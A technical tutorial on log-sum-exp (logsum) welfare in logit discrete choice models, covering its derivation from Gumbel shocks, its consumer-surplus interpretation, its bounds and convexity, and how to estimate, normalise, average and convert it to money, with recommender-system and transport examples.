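# Log-Sum-Exp Welfare in Logit Choice Models: Deriving It, Computing It, and Judging Its Rise with the Number of Alternatives

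## How the logit model describes a user's choice

The logit model is a statistical model of how people pick one option from a limited set, such as one of several ways to get to work or one video from a short list. It takes a number for each option's predicted appeal and gives the probability that a person picks each option. Economists have used it since the 1970s to forecast demand and to value changes in the options people have. Theorists of recommender systems (the software that selects and ranks items for users of sites such as YouTube) now use it to study how well those systems serve people. Both groups often measure a person's benefit from the whole set by the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the appeal numbers, usually called log-sum-exp welfare or the logsum.

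Suppose a user opens a video app one evening and finds a cooking lesson, highlights of a football match and a travel film. The user can watch one of them or close the app, and chooses the cooking lesson. A list containing only the cooking lesson would have been just as good that evening, but worse on evenings when the user would have preferred the football highlights. The value of a list must therefore be an average over many such evenings, and calculating that average requires a model of what varies from one evening to the next.

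### Scores and shocks

The options a user can pick from form the *choice set*. Here it has four members, because the user can also close the app. Modellers call choosing none of the items the *outside option* and usually give it a score of 0, so the other scores are measured relative to it.

A user's utility from an item is how much the user gets out of it. The predictable part is the item's *score*, v, which a platform might estimate from the user's viewing history and the video's topic. The rest is the *shock*, ε, which is random as far as the modeller knows. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?*, give the user's current mood as an example of a shock. In their model, every score lies between 0 and 1, and the platform shows each user the K available items with the highest scores, the *top-K list*. The user can choose only from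 this list, with no outside option.

The choice set can be hard to define in practice. Stathopoulos, in *Logit with multiple alternatives*, uses the example of commuters. Someone without a driving licence can't drive to work, and someone who has never heard of the bus service can't really choose it, but it is unclear how a modeller should represent awareness. The same difficulty arises with a video so far down the screen that the user never scrolls to it. Modellers usually define the set by a fixed rule.

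The *random utility model* then has two parts. The utility of item i is

Uᵢ = vᵢ + εᵢ

and the user takes the item with the highest utility. Nothing is random from the user's side. The user knows how appealing each video is tonight, and only the modeller has to guess.

To get probabilities out of this rule, the modeller needs a distribution for the shocks. The logit model uses the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians also use for things like the highest river level of the year. The probability that a Gumbel shock falls below x is

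exp(−exp(−(x − m)/β))

where m sets the location and β, the *scale*, sets the spread. The mean is m + βγ, with γ ≈ 0.577 (Euler's constant), and the standard deviation is πβ/√6, or about 1.28β. Yao and colleagues set m = −βγ, so that the shocks average zero. (Their paper labels πβ/√6 the variance, which is a slip: the variance is the square of that.) Each item gets its own independent shock, and all the shocks share the same β.

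The main reason to use the Gumbel distribution is that it leads to a simple formula, and using it sacrifices little realism. Yao and colleagues point out that it is nearly indistinguishable from the normal distribution in data, with slightly thicker tails that allow for more odd choices.

### From shocks to probabilities

The derivation is short enough to give in full. Set m to 0 for the moment, since adding the same constant to every shock changes no comparison between items. Suppose item i turns out to have utility exactly x. The user picks it if every other item comes in below x. For item k the probability of that is exp(−exp(−(x − vₖ)/β)), and because the shocks are independent, these probabilities multiply. Multiply again by the probability density of item i's utility at x, collect the terms, and the result is

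(1/β) · exp(vᵢ/β) · exp(−x/β) · exp(−S · exp(−x/β)), where S = Σₖ exp(vₖ/β)

It remains to integrate over every possible x. Substituting t = exp(−x/β) turns the integral into exp(vᵢ/β) times the integral of exp(−St) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S. Hence

P(i) = exp(vᵢ/β) / Σₖ exp(vₖ/β)

This is the logit probability. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, gets there by another route, lumping all the other items into one composite rival. The best of several Gumbel utilities with a common scale is itself Gumbel-distributed, so the problem shrinks to a contest between two options. (The same fact yields the closed formula for what the list is worth.)

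Give the cooking lesson a score of 1, the football 0.6 and the travel film 0.2, with 0 for closing the app. The formula then gives these probabilities at three values of the scale:

| Option | Score | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking lesson | 1.0 | 98.2% | 56.0% | 27.8% |
| Football highlights | 0.6 | 1.8% | 25.2% | 25.7% |
| Travel film | 0.2 | 0.03% | 11.3% | 23.7% |
| Close the app | 0 | under 0.01% | 7.6% | 22.8% |

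As β goes to 0, the shocks vanish and the user always chooses the item with the highest score. This is how the textbook consumer behaves, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences noted in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), its account of the work behind that year's economics prize. As β goes to infinity, the shocks outweigh the scores, and each of the J options is chosen with probability 1/J regardless of its score.

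Only the ratio v/β enters the formula. Doubling every score and β leaves every probability unchanged, so choices alone cannot identify β. Modellers commonly set it to 1. Stathopoulos warns students that a parameter they cannot identify still exists, which matters here because doubling the scores and β also doubles the logsum. Adding the same constant to every score also leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it shifts the logsum by that constant.

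The notation varies between sources. Bierlaire and Stathopoulos write 1/β as μ, and the Swedish Academy writes it as σ, so in their formulas the parameter multiplies the score. Yao and colleagues use σ for the score itself. They also once write the exponent as β times the score, but it should be the score divided by β, as in their Lemma 1.

### Independence from irrelevant alternatives

Divide one logit probability by another and the sum in the denominator cancels:

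P(i)/P(j) = exp((vᵢ − vⱼ)/β)

The odds between two items depend on their own scores and not on the other options in the choice set, a property economists call *independence from irrelevant alternatives*. At β = 0.5, the odds of cooking over football are about 2.2 to 1, whether or not the travel film is there. If the platform drops the travel film, its 11.3% probability goes to the remaining options in proportion to their existing probabilities, so cooking rises to 63.1%, football to 28.4% and closing the app to 8.5%.

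This is useful for fitting the model because, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains, an analyst can estimate the parameters for two alternatives from data on only the people who chose one or the other. But it is a strong assumption, and it fails when alternatives closely resemble one another. For example, a second, nearly identical cooking lesson ought to take its viewers mainly from the first.

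The assumption can also conflict with data in less obvious ways. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, consider four options a, b, c and d. Suppose people pick a from {a, d} more often than they pick b from {b, d}. Under the logit model, they must then also pick a more often than b from {a, b, c}. If they don't, no assignment of scores can make the model fit their choices.

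Alós-Ferrer and Mihm's general test works with whatever sets the data contain. It uses chains of options that return to their starting point, where each neighbouring pair appears together in some observed set. For each chain, the test compares the product of the choice frequencies going round one way with the product going round the other way. The logit model can fit the data exactly if and only if the two products are equal for every such chain. The test suits recommendation data well because a platform's logs hold only the lists that the platform chose to show. But if the data cover only the pairs a–d, b–d and c–d, the model can fit every possible set of frequencies, so a perfect fit is no evidence for it.

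### Luce and McFadden

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 without using shocks. He started from an axiom that the chance of choosing an option from a large set equals the chance that the choice falls within a smaller set containing that option, times the chance of choosing the option from the smaller set alone. In the video example, the user picks cooking or football 81.1% of the time, and would pick cooking 69.0% of the time if those were the only two options. The product is 56.0%, which matches the probability of cooking in the table. Luce showed that under this axiom each option can be assigned a positive number, so that its probability is its number divided by the sum of the numbers for all the options. He called this number "strict utility" (Varotto, Krueger and Bierlaire, 2022, *Modelling travel behaviour*). In the notation used here, it is exp(v/β).

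The idea of utility with a random part is older than Luce's formula. Varotto and colleagues trace it to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 used normally distributed errors to describe how imperfectly people tell two things apart. According to *Logit* (2009), a chapter of the textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, Jacob Marschak showed in 1960 that Luce's axioms are consistent with people maximising utility. A. A. J. Marley then showed that Gumbel shocks produce the logit formula. In 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden proved the converse, that the shocks must be Gumbel if choices follow the formula.

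McFadden also made it possible to estimate the model. He wrote Luce's strict utility, previously an abstract number, as the exponential of a weighted sum of measurable attributes, such as travel time and cost, and estimated the weights from surveys of individual travellers. San Francisco's BART rail system, then under construction, provided a good test. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team used surveys made before it opened to forecast 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden (2002) admits in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, and they predicted a bus share of 14.9% when the actual share was 12.2%.

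The psychologists and McFadden explained the randomness in choice differently, and the difference bears directly on welfare. In the psychological tradition, as the Swedish Academy describes it, people's choices are intrinsically probabilistic. McFadden treated each person's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to the analyst's ignorance of that person's tastes and circumstances. On his reading, the shock is a real part of what the person likes that the analyst can't see.

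### What the user gets from the list

Recommender theory took over this reading along with the formula. In Yao and colleagues' model, a user's welfare is the expected utility of the item the user picks:

W = E[ maxᵢ (vᵢ + εᵢ) ]

The expectation averages over the shocks, that is, over all the evenings the user might have had. Because the maximum is over score plus shock, the definition counts the shock as a benefit. Each shock averages zero, but the shock of the *chosen* option averages well above zero, since a high shock is often why the user chose it. In the video example at β = 0.5, the chosen option has an average score of 0.73 and an average shock of 0.56, so the list is worth 1.29, which is more than the score of the best video on it.

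The 0.73 alone is *mean-score welfare*, the average score of the chosen item, excluding the shocks. Some recommender theory defines welfare without shocks. In *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026), for example, a user who consumes content of quality q gets utility q, and welfare is the expected quality of what the platform recommends.

These measures can disagree about whether a change helps the user. Removing the travel film from the example raises mean-score welfare from 0.73 to 0.80, because the user no longer spends some evenings on a low-scoring video. It lowers expected utility from 1.29 to 1.23, because the travel film was what the user most wanted on those evenings. Which measure to trust depends on whether the shocks are real tastes or mistakes such as misclicks.

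An item's *marginal gain* is the increase in a welfare measure when that item joins the set. A measure is *monotone* if adding an item never lowers it, and *submodular* if an item's marginal gain never grows as the set it joins gets larger. Expected utility is monotone because a maximum cannot fall when an option is added, and Yao and colleagues prove that it is also submodular. Mean-score welfare is not monotone because putting the travel film back on the list lowers it.

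## Deriving the log-sum-exp formula

Finding the expected utility of a list, E[ maxᵢ (vᵢ + εᵢ) ], means averaging over every combination of shocks, which for ten items is an integral in ten dimensions. With Gumbel shocks that average zero, the answer fits on one line:

E[ maxᵢ (vᵢ + εᵢ) ] = β log Σᵢ exp(vᵢ/β)

The log is the natural logarithm, and the right-hand side is called the logsum. Few other shock distributions give a closed formula. With normally distributed shocks, even the choice probabilities don't have one, as the transport economist Kenneth Small (2005) explains in *Fundamentals of Economic Demand Modeling*.

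In a small example, three videos, A, B and C, have scores of 1, 2 and 3. The scale β is 1, and there is no outside option, so the user must watch one of them. The exponentials of the scores are 2.718, 7.389 and 20.086, which add up to 30.193. Dividing each by the total gives choice probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. The logarithm of the total is 3.408, so the list is worth 0.408 more than the score of its best video.

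### The best of several Gumbel utilities

The most direct derivation finds the distribution of the best utility and then takes its mean. Give every shock location m and scale β. The best utility on the list is below x exactly when every item's utility is below x. For item i, the probability of that is exp(−exp(−(x − vᵢ − m)/β)). The shocks are independent, so these probabilities multiply, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

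Pr(best < x) = exp(−Σᵢ exp(−(x − vᵢ − m)/β))

Every term in the sum contains the factor exp(−(x − m)/β). Taking it outside leaves S = Σᵢ exp(vᵢ/β), the same sum that sits in the denominator of the logit probabilities:

Pr(best < x) = exp(−S · exp(−(x − m)/β))

Because S is positive, it equals exp((β log S)/β), and it can go back inside the inner exponential:

Pr(best < x) = exp(−exp(−(x − m − β log S)/β))

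This is again a Gumbel distribution with scale β, but its location has moved from m to m + β log S. The whole list therefore behaves like a single item with score β log S. Raising scores or adding items shifts the distribution to the right without changing its shape, so the standard deviation of the best utility is about 1.28β whether the list has three items or three thousand. Normal shocks lack this property because the largest of several normal variables is not normal.

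Since a Gumbel distribution's mean is its location plus βγ, the expected utility of the best item is

m + β log S + βγ

Euler's constant, γ, comes from the Gumbel distribution's lopsided shape. Its right tail is longer than its left, which pulls the mean above the location. To get the number, set m = 0 and β = 1, write the mean of one shock as an integral and substitute t = exp(−x). The integral becomes

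∫ (−log t) · exp(−t) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

and its value is γ. Yao and colleagues evaluate it as minus the derivative of the gamma function (the extension of the factorial to all positive numbers) at 1. Their zero-mean shocks have m = −βγ, so the two constants cancel and leave β log S.

Some authors leave the constant in. Small's version of the Gumbel distribution has location 0, which would raise the expected utility in the example from 3.408 to 3.985. The extra 0.577 is the same for every list, so it cancels when an analyst subtracts one list's value from another's, but not when the analyst divides them. With zero-mean shocks, the three-video list is worth 13.6% more than a list containing only C. With Small's shocks, it is worth 11.4% more, although the user makes the same choices in both cases. A report that gives welfare as a percentage or ratio therefore needs to state which zero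 point it uses for utility.

The derivation of the logit probabilities also shows that the winning utility has the same distribution whichever item wins. In the density for "item i wins with utility x", the only factor specific to item i is exp(vᵢ/β), which doesn't involve x. Yao and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the mean by integrating directly. In the example with zero-mean shocks, the user gets 3.408 on average both on the evenings spent with A and on those spent with C. A has a score of only 1, so the user chooses it only when factors the modeller can't see make up the whole difference between its score and the higher ones. A's shock averages 2.408 on the evenings when the user chooses A, while C's averages 0.408 on the evenings when the user chooses C.

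Over all evenings, the chosen video's average score is 2.575 and its average shock is 0.832. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) lets Gumbel shocks affect choices but excludes them from the user's utility, so it would count only the average score of 2.575.

### Areas under demand curves

Economists also derive the formula from *consumer surplus*, the difference between what a person is willing to pay for a good and what they actually pay. On a graph with price on the vertical axis and quantity on the horizontal, it is the area under the demand curve and above the market price. When the price falls, the surplus grows by the area to the left of the demand curve between the old and new prices.

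Bierlaire's *Forecasting* adapts the graph to choices from a list. The probability of choosing item i, P(i), replaces the quantity, and minus the item's score replaces the price, so a higher score acts like a lower price. If item i's score rises while the other scores stay fixed, the change in surplus is the integral of P(i) from the old score to the new one.

That integral is easy because of a property of the logsum that comes up throughout the theory. Differentiate the logsum with respect to one score:

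∂(β log S)/∂vᵢ = β · (1/S) · (1/β) · exp(vᵢ/β) = exp(vᵢ/β)/S = P(i)

The slope of the logsum in an item's score is the probability that the user chooses that item. Suppose C improves by a tiny amount. On the evenings when the user would have watched C anyway, the user gains exactly that amount. On most other evenings nothing changes. On the rare evenings when C was so close behind the best item that the improvement makes the user switch to C, the gain is smaller than the improvement, so these evenings contribute a negligible amount. In the example, raising C's score by 0.1 increases the logsum by 0.068, and raising A's by 0.1 increases it by 0.009. Both gains are slightly above 0.1 times the choice probability because the probability rises with the score.

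Since P(i) is the derivative of the logsum, integrating it from the old score to the new one gives the change in the logsum. If A's creator improves it enough to raise its score from 1 to 3, the probability that the user watches it rises from 0.090 to 0.422, and the logsum rises from 3.408 to 3.862, a gain of 0.454. On 9.0% of evenings the user would have chosen A anyway and gains the full 2 points, which contributes 0.180. On another 33.2% the user switches to A from something else and gains between 0 and 2 points, about 0.83 on average, which contributes the remaining 0.274.

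### Why the order of integration does not matter

Often several scores change at once. Bierlaire changes them one at a time and adds up the areas, but the total might depend on which item's score changes first.

Suppose that A improves from 1 to 3 and B from 2 to 3, so that all three videos end with a score of 3. The areas under the demand curves are:

| Order of changes | Area for A | Area for B | Total |
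|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.454 | 0.237 | 0.691 |
| B first, then A | 0.340 | 0.351 | 0.691 |

Whichever video improves second competes with one that has already improved, so fewer users choose it and its area is smaller. The reduction is 0.114 in both cases, so the totals agree. But the split between the two videos depends on the order, so an analyst who wants to credit part of the 0.691 to A needs a rule for dividing it.

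The reductions match because the logit model treats rivals symmetrically. If B's score rises slightly, A's choice probability falls at the rate P(A)P(B)/β. If A's score rises slightly, B's probability falls at the same rate, which at the original scores is 0.022 per point. In symbols,

∂P(i)/∂vⱼ = ∂P(j)/∂vᵢ = −P(i)P(j)/β for i ≠ j

Bierlaire's condition for the integral to be *path independent* is that these cross-derivatives are equal. Path independence means that every route from the old scores to the new ones gives the same total. The condition can fail in other demand models, and the surplus from a policy would then depend on the order in which the analyst entered the changes. It always holds for logit because each choice probability is a partial derivative of the logsum, so the two cross-derivatives are the same second derivative taken in different orders.

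With path independence settled, the general result takes one more step. Change item 1's score, then item 2's, and so on to the end of the list. Each change contributes a difference between two logsums, and the logsum after one change is also the logsum before the next. When the differences are added, everything cancels except the last logsum and the first:

change in surplus = β log Σ exp(new vᵢ/β) − β log Σ exp(old vᵢ/β)

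Areas measure only changes in welfare, so this derivation does not determine its level. *Discrete Choice Modeling*, a set of lecture slides from New York University's business school, gives expected consumer surplus as the logsum, converted into money, plus an unknown constant. In units of utility, at least, we can find the constant by considering a list with one item. If the shocks have zero mean, the item's expected utility equals its score. The logsum of a single score is also that score, so the constant is zero.

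The derivation extends to longer lists if an absent item is treated as having a score of minus infinity. Small describes a new alternative this way, as a rise in its score from minus infinity to a finite number. C alone is worth 3. Adding B contributes an area of 0.313, and then adding A contributes 0.094, for a total of 3.408 after rounding, which matches the value obtained from the distribution of the best utility.

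### What Small and Rosen established

Economists did not always have a general justification for using these areas when people choose between whole alternatives. In textbook demand theory, a person buys slightly less of a good when its price rises slightly. But a commuter choosing between a train and a bus takes one or the other, and at some price the commuter's demand for the train drops from one trip to none. Transport researchers had been measuring the benefits of such choices for some time, and Bierlaire's references include a 1971 article on the subject by H. Neuburger. However, Small and Rosen (1981), in *Applied Welfare Economics with Discrete Choice Models*, observed that little had been said about how welfare economics should handle such choices in general.

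Small and Rosen showed how to modify the conventional methods and gave rules for calculating the burden of a tax and the value of a change in quality. Batley and Dekker (2019) explain the approach in *The Intuition Behind Income Effects of Price Changes in Discrete Choice Models*. A person picks one of two mutually exclusive goods, decides how much of it to buy, and spends the remaining income on everything else. Small and Rosen replace the yes-or-no choice with its probability. Expected demand for a good is then the probability of choosing it times the quantity bought once it is chosen, and this varies smoothly with price even though no single person's choice does. The area under the expected demand curve again measures consumer surplus.

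If a person who chooses a good always buys exactly one unit, the quantity drops out of the integral, leaving only the choice probability. For the logit model, the result is the difference of logsums. The treatment of quality matters for recommender systems because a free video has no price, but its quality can change.

Batley and Dekker identify five assumptions behind Small and Rosen's measure and show that some imply others, so only three are independent: the person buys one unit of whichever good they choose, an extra pound of income adds the same utility whichever good that is, and the utility of an extra pound doesn't change with the prices of the goods. These assumptions fail when a price change makes people noticeably richer or poorer and alters how they value money, as a large rise in rents might. Batley and Dekker argue that analysts should then relax the assumptions and allow the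 quantity bought to vary as well.

All three assumptions concern income and prices. They matter when an analyst wants to measure the benefit in money, but the logsum in units of utility doesn't depend on them. Its derivation from the distribution of the best utility uses only the scores and the Gumbel shocks, so it holds even if income affects the scores in complicated ways.

### Upper and lower bounds

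The logsum always lies within a known distance of the highest score. For a list of n items,

max v ≤ β log Σ exp(vᵢ/β) ≤ max v + β log n

The sum S contains the term exp(max v/β) and its other terms are positive, so S is at least exp(max v/β). Each of its n terms is at most exp(max v/β), so S is at most n exp(max v/β). Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives max v ≤ β log S ≤ max v + β log n.

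The logsum cannot fall below the best score, because a user could always watch the top-scoring video and get its score on average, and being free to switch can only help. It equals this lower limit only when the list has a single item. The upper limit is the value the list would have if every item scored as high as the best one, so the logsum reaches it only when all the scores are equal. At β = 1, a list of a thousand items is worth at most 6.91 more than its best score.

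The scale determines how far apart the limits are. Here is the example again, with a small and a large β alongside the original:

| β | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Lower limit | Logsum | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 3 | 3.000 | 3.110 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 3 | 3.408 | 4.099 |
| 10 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 0.367 | 3 | 13.019 | 13.986 |

At β = 0.1 the user almost always watches C, and the other two videos add about five millionths to the value of the list. As β shrinks towards zero, the limits converge to the highest score, which is why mathematicians also call log-sum-exp a smooth version of the maximum.

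At β = 10 the logsum is about 13, although no video scores above 3. When β is large, the logsum is close to the average score plus β log n, which here is 2 + 10.986. The 10.986 depends only on the number of videos and the size of the shocks, so it would be the same if all three videos were terrible. We therefore can't tell from a high logsum alone whether the items are good, or whether there are many of them and the model gives the shocks a large scale.

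The proof of the bounds also suggests a safe way to compute the measure. With a small β the exponentials become enormous: at β = 0.004, C's exponential is exp(750), which is too large for the standard number format on most computers. Taking out the highest score first avoids the problem:

β log Σ exp(vᵢ/β) = max v + β log Σ exp((vᵢ − max v)/β)

Every exponent on the right is now zero or negative, so each exponential is at most 1. If the computer rounds very small exponentials to zero, the error is negligible.

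### Convexity in the scores

The logsum is *convex* in the scores: its value at the average of two sets of scores is never more than the average of its values at the two sets. If v and w are two sets of scores for the same items and t is a weight between 0 and 1, then

logsum(t·v + (1 − t)·w) ≤ t·logsum(v) + (1 − t)·logsum(w)

To see why, consider one evening, with the shocks fixed, and take t to be one half. The best video under the averaged scores has a utility halfway between its utility under v and its utility under w. The best utility under v is at least as high as that video's utility under v, and the same holds for w. The best utility under the averaged scores is therefore no more than the average of the two best utilities. This holds every evening, so it also holds on average, and the argument works for other weights too. It doesn't use the Gumbel distribution, so expected utility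 is convex in the scores whatever distribution the shocks have.

Calculus gives the same result for logit and shows how sharply the logsum curves. Suppose each score changes at its own constant rate. The second derivative of the logsum is then the variance of those rates across the items, weighted by the choice probabilities, divided by β. A variance can't be negative, so the logsum never curves downwards. It is straight only when every score changes at the same rate, and it then changes at that rate too.

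The second derivative of welfare with respect to a single item's score is P(i)(1 − P(i))/β. This is positive, so each further increase in the score adds more welfare than the last, because the user chooses the item more often. Gains from adding items can still diminish, since adding an item is a different change from raising a score.

Convexity also means that, for a given average score, differences between scores raise a user's welfare. Take one user with scores of 1, 2 and 3 for videos A, B and C, and another with scores of 3, 2 and 1. Each has a logsum of 3.408. An analyst who first averaged their scores would get 2 for every video and a logsum of 3.099, missing 0.309 of each user's welfare because the averages hide each user's favourite. Random errors in estimated scores instead raise the computed logsum on average, even if they average zero for every video, because the formula treats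 them as real differences between the videos.

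## Computing the measure from choice data

To measure the value of its lists, a platform starts with a log of the items each user saw and the item, if any, the user picked. Transport planners start with trip surveys that record the same kind of data. The analyst then defines the choice sets, estimates the scores, fixes a zero point, computes a logsum for each user, averages over users, converts the average into a useful unit and compares scenarios. Most mistakes made after the estimation step don't change the model's fit to the data, so a good fit doesn't rule them out.

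### Choice sets and scores

The choice set should contain exactly the options the user could have picked that evening. The earlier list of a cooking lesson, football highlights and a travel film, with scores of 1, 0.6 and 0.2, a score of 0 for closing the app, and β = 0.5, has a logsum of 1.29. If the analyst also counts 100 videos with a score of 0 that sat too far down the page for anyone to see, the logsum rises to 2.36, although nothing has changed for the user. The predicted choices reveal the mistake, because the model predicts that the user will pick one of the unseen videos on 88% of evenings. The opposite mistake is to keep only the evenings that ended in a click. This removes the outside option from the data, so the analyst can no longer measure the other scores against it.

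Analysts usually estimate the scores by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. If dₙᵢ is 1 when user n picked item i and 0 otherwise, the quantity to maximise is

log-likelihood = Σₙ Σᵢ dₙᵢ log Pₙ(i)

where Pₙ(i) is the logit probability. Suppose the log covers 1,000 evenings on which similar users saw the same three videos. They chose cooking 560 times, football 252 times and the travel film 112 times, and closed the app 76 times. With a separate score for each video, the likelihood is highest when the predicted probabilities equal these shares. The estimate of v/β for cooking is therefore log(560/76), or 1.997, and the estimates for football and travel are 1.199 and 0.388. The true values in the example are 2, 1.2 and 0.4.

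A real catalogue has too many items for this, so modellers use McFadden's weighted sum of attributes and estimate the weights. *Multiple Choice*, a textbook chapter on such models, uses data on 2,779 business trips between Toronto and Montreal. The data include the cost and travel time of each trip by train, plane, bus and car, including the three modes the traveller rejected. No formula gives the best weights directly, but the log-likelihood has a single peak, so a computer will find them by adjusting the weights until the log-likelihood stops rising.

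Problems at this step are usually visible. If nobody picked a video, the likelihood keeps rising as its score falls, so the estimate drifts towards minus infinity. A positive weight on price often means that the more expensive options are better in ways the data don't include. On a platform, position on the screen causes a similar problem because users click on what is at the top. A model without position as an attribute then overestimates the scores of the videos shown there.

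### Choices reveal only v/β

The log is 1.997 for cooking, which could mean a score of 1 with β = 0.5, a score of 2 with β = 1, or a score of 20 with β = 10. All three fit the 1,000 evenings equally well, but the logsum is 1.29 in the first case, 2.58 in the second and 25.8 in the third. Setting β = 1, the usual convention, means measuring utility in units of the shocks' scale.

Theoretical papers often fix the scores instead. Yao and colleagues normalise every score to lie between 0 and 1, "without loss of generality". That is correct as long as β shrinks in the same proportion as the scores. But they set β to 0.1 in their simulations, which fixes the ratio of the scores to β that choice data would otherwise determine. At that value, a user prefers a perfect match to a complete mismatch by odds of about 22,000 to 1, compared with 2.7 to 1 when β = 1.

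The choice of β also determines how much variety is worth. Five perfectly matched videos have a logsum of 1 + β log 5, while one has a logsum of 1. The other four videos add 0.16 if β is 0.1 and 1.61 if β is 1, so they are worth more than the first video when β is 1. Picking β therefore means assuming how much users gain from the random part of their tastes. Some of Yao and colleagues' experiments use MovieLens, a set of film ratings. Ratings don't record which film a user picked from a list, so they could not have supplied a value for β either.

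β can be estimated from choice data by including the normalised score in the model as an attribute. The score's estimated weight is 1/β. If users pick an item with a score of 1 over an item with a score of 0 88% of the time, the weight is log(0.88/0.12), or about 2, so β is about 0.5. Assuming a β of 0.1 would greatly overstate how predictable these users are.

### The zero point

Adding a constant c to every score shifts the logsum by c, because each term in the sum gains a factor of exp(c/β), which becomes c after taking the logarithm and multiplying by β. Since the choice probabilities stay the same, the data cannot determine c, and the analyst has to give one option a score of 0 and measure the others from it. Here is what happens when the platform drops the travel film, under three choices of that option:

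| Option with score 0 | Logsum with travel film | Logsum without | Loss | Loss in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the app | 1.290 | 1.230 | 0.060 | 4.6% |
| Football highlights | 0.690 | 0.630 | 0.060 | 8.7% |
| Cooking lesson | 0.290 | 0.230 | 0.060 | 20.7% |

The loss is 0.060 in every row, but the percentage more than quadruples from top to bottom. A headline such as "users lost a fifth of their welfare from the change" could be entirely due to the analyst's choice of base. (Efficiency ratios such as the price of anarchy have the same weakness.) *logsum*, a documentation page for the R package choicer, therefore warns that only differences between scenarios are meaningful.

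Differences in logsums are also wrong if the zero point moves between the two scenarios. This can easily happen when an analyst refits the model after a change and the software picks a new base option. The sign of this error is that every user's logsum shifts by nearly the same amount, even for users the change could not have affected.

It is most useful to set the outside option's score to 0. The outside option then adds exp(0) = 1 to the sum, so an empty list has a logsum of β log 1 = 0, whereas it would be minus infinity without an outside option. With this normalization, the logsum is never negative and measures how much better off the user is with the list than without it.

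The anchor also gives a quick check on the calculation. The probability of choosing the outside option is 1 divided by the sum, so

logsum = −β log P(outside option)

In the log, users closed the app on 7.6% of evenings, so the logsum is −0.5 × log 0.076 = 1.29. Apart from β, its level depends only on how often users close the app, whatever their reason. If a rival app improves, more users close this one, so the estimated scores of all its videos fall and the logsum falls with them, although the videos are as good as before. The zero also means different things for different users, because a user with a good book at hand and a user stuck in a waiting room both get 0 for closing the app.

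### Averaging over users

Once the scores and the zero are set, the analyst computes a logsum for each user, factoring out the highest score first, and then averages the logsums. Computing a single logsum from the averaged scores would save work, but it gives too low a figure whenever users differ in their relative scores, because the logsum is convex (*Jensen's inequality*).

The error can reverse a decision. Suppose a platform has two users and must choose between two lists of two videos each, with β = 1 and the usual outside option. The specialist list has a chess video and a gardening video. One user gives chess a score of 3 and gardening −1, and the other user's scores are the reverse. The general list has two comedy clips, and both users give each clip a score of 1.5.

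| List | First user's logsum | Second user's logsum | Average logsum | Logsum of average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 3.066 | 3.066 | 3.066 | 1.862 |
| General | 2.299 | 2.299 | 2.299 | 2.299 |

Each user has something to love on the specialist list, which is better for both of them. After averaging, chess and gardening both score 1, and the general list appears to win. To catch the mistake, an analyst can split the users into groups with similar tastes and recompute: if the total rises with every finer split, the averages were hiding people's favourites. (Very fine splits leave little data per group, and then noise in the scores also raises the total.)

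The average also needs weights. Transport studies weight each survey respondent by the number of people in the population who face the same scores. Software such as choicer returns one logsum per choice situation, so a plain average over a platform's log gives someone who opens the app thirty times a month ten times the weight of someone who opens it three times. This weighting is correct for the total monthly benefit but not for the benefit to a typical user. Any average over the log also leaves out people who gave up on the platform before the log began.

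Adding up utility across people also assumes that a unit of utility means the same for each of them. Setting β to 1 for everyone makes this assumption by treating everyone's shocks as equally large. A common unit such as money at least makes the comparison explicit.

### Conversion to money

The *marginal utility of income*, λ, is the utility a person gets from one more euro. Dividing a change in the logsum by λ converts it into euros. If price enters the score as one term of a weighted sum, λ is minus the weight on price, because paying one euro less has the same effect as having one euro more. Dividing by λ also removes the unknown scale, since doubling the scores and β doubles both the logsum and λ and leaves their ratio unchanged.

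Delle Site, de Palma and Kilani (2021), in *Consumers' welfare and compensating variation*, calculate the welfare loss from a congestion charge. Their logit model, fitted to 221,571 observations from the area around Lyon, includes only travel time and a constant for each way of travelling. An hour of travel lowers the score by 1.731. The model has no price, so they take a value of time of €9.17 an hour from other research, which makes λ 1.731/9.17, or 0.189 per euro. They then imagine commuters on a single route into a city centre, who face a charge of €3.46 for driving. The share who drive falls from 63.3% to 51.3%, and the lighter traffic shortens the drive from 0.48 to 0.39 hours. The logsum falls by 0.283, and dividing by λ gives an average loss of €1.50 per trip.

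Those who keep driving lose about €2.62 each, since the faster journey makes up for only part of the charge. Those who switch lose €1.32 on average, and everyone else loses nothing. The €1.50 includes only travellers' losses. The charge also raises €1.77 per trip (51.3% of €3.46), which is more than travellers lose, so reporting only the logsum would make a worthwhile policy look harmful.

Dividing by λ can fail when λ varies from person to person. Some models, covered in a later section, draw each person's weight on price from a distribution. If the distribution allows weights close to zero, a few people get enormous money values, and the average may not exist. *R/surplus.R*, which does the conversion in choicer, stops with an error message in this case. If λ differs only between groups, the analyst divides each group's logsum by that group's λ before averaging. Richer people usually have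 a smaller λ, so the same gain in utility is worth more euros when it goes to them.

### When income affects the choice

Dividing by a single λ assumes *no income effects*, meaning that a person's income doesn't affect which option they choose. One test is to raise every option's price by the same amount in the model. If the predicted choices change, income matters. The assumption is reasonable for a bus fare and doubtful for a house or a child's schooling. De Jong, Daly and colleagues (2005), in *The logsum as an evaluation measure*, consider the formula usable with a current average λ even when the assumption fails, provided the change is small relative to people's incomes.

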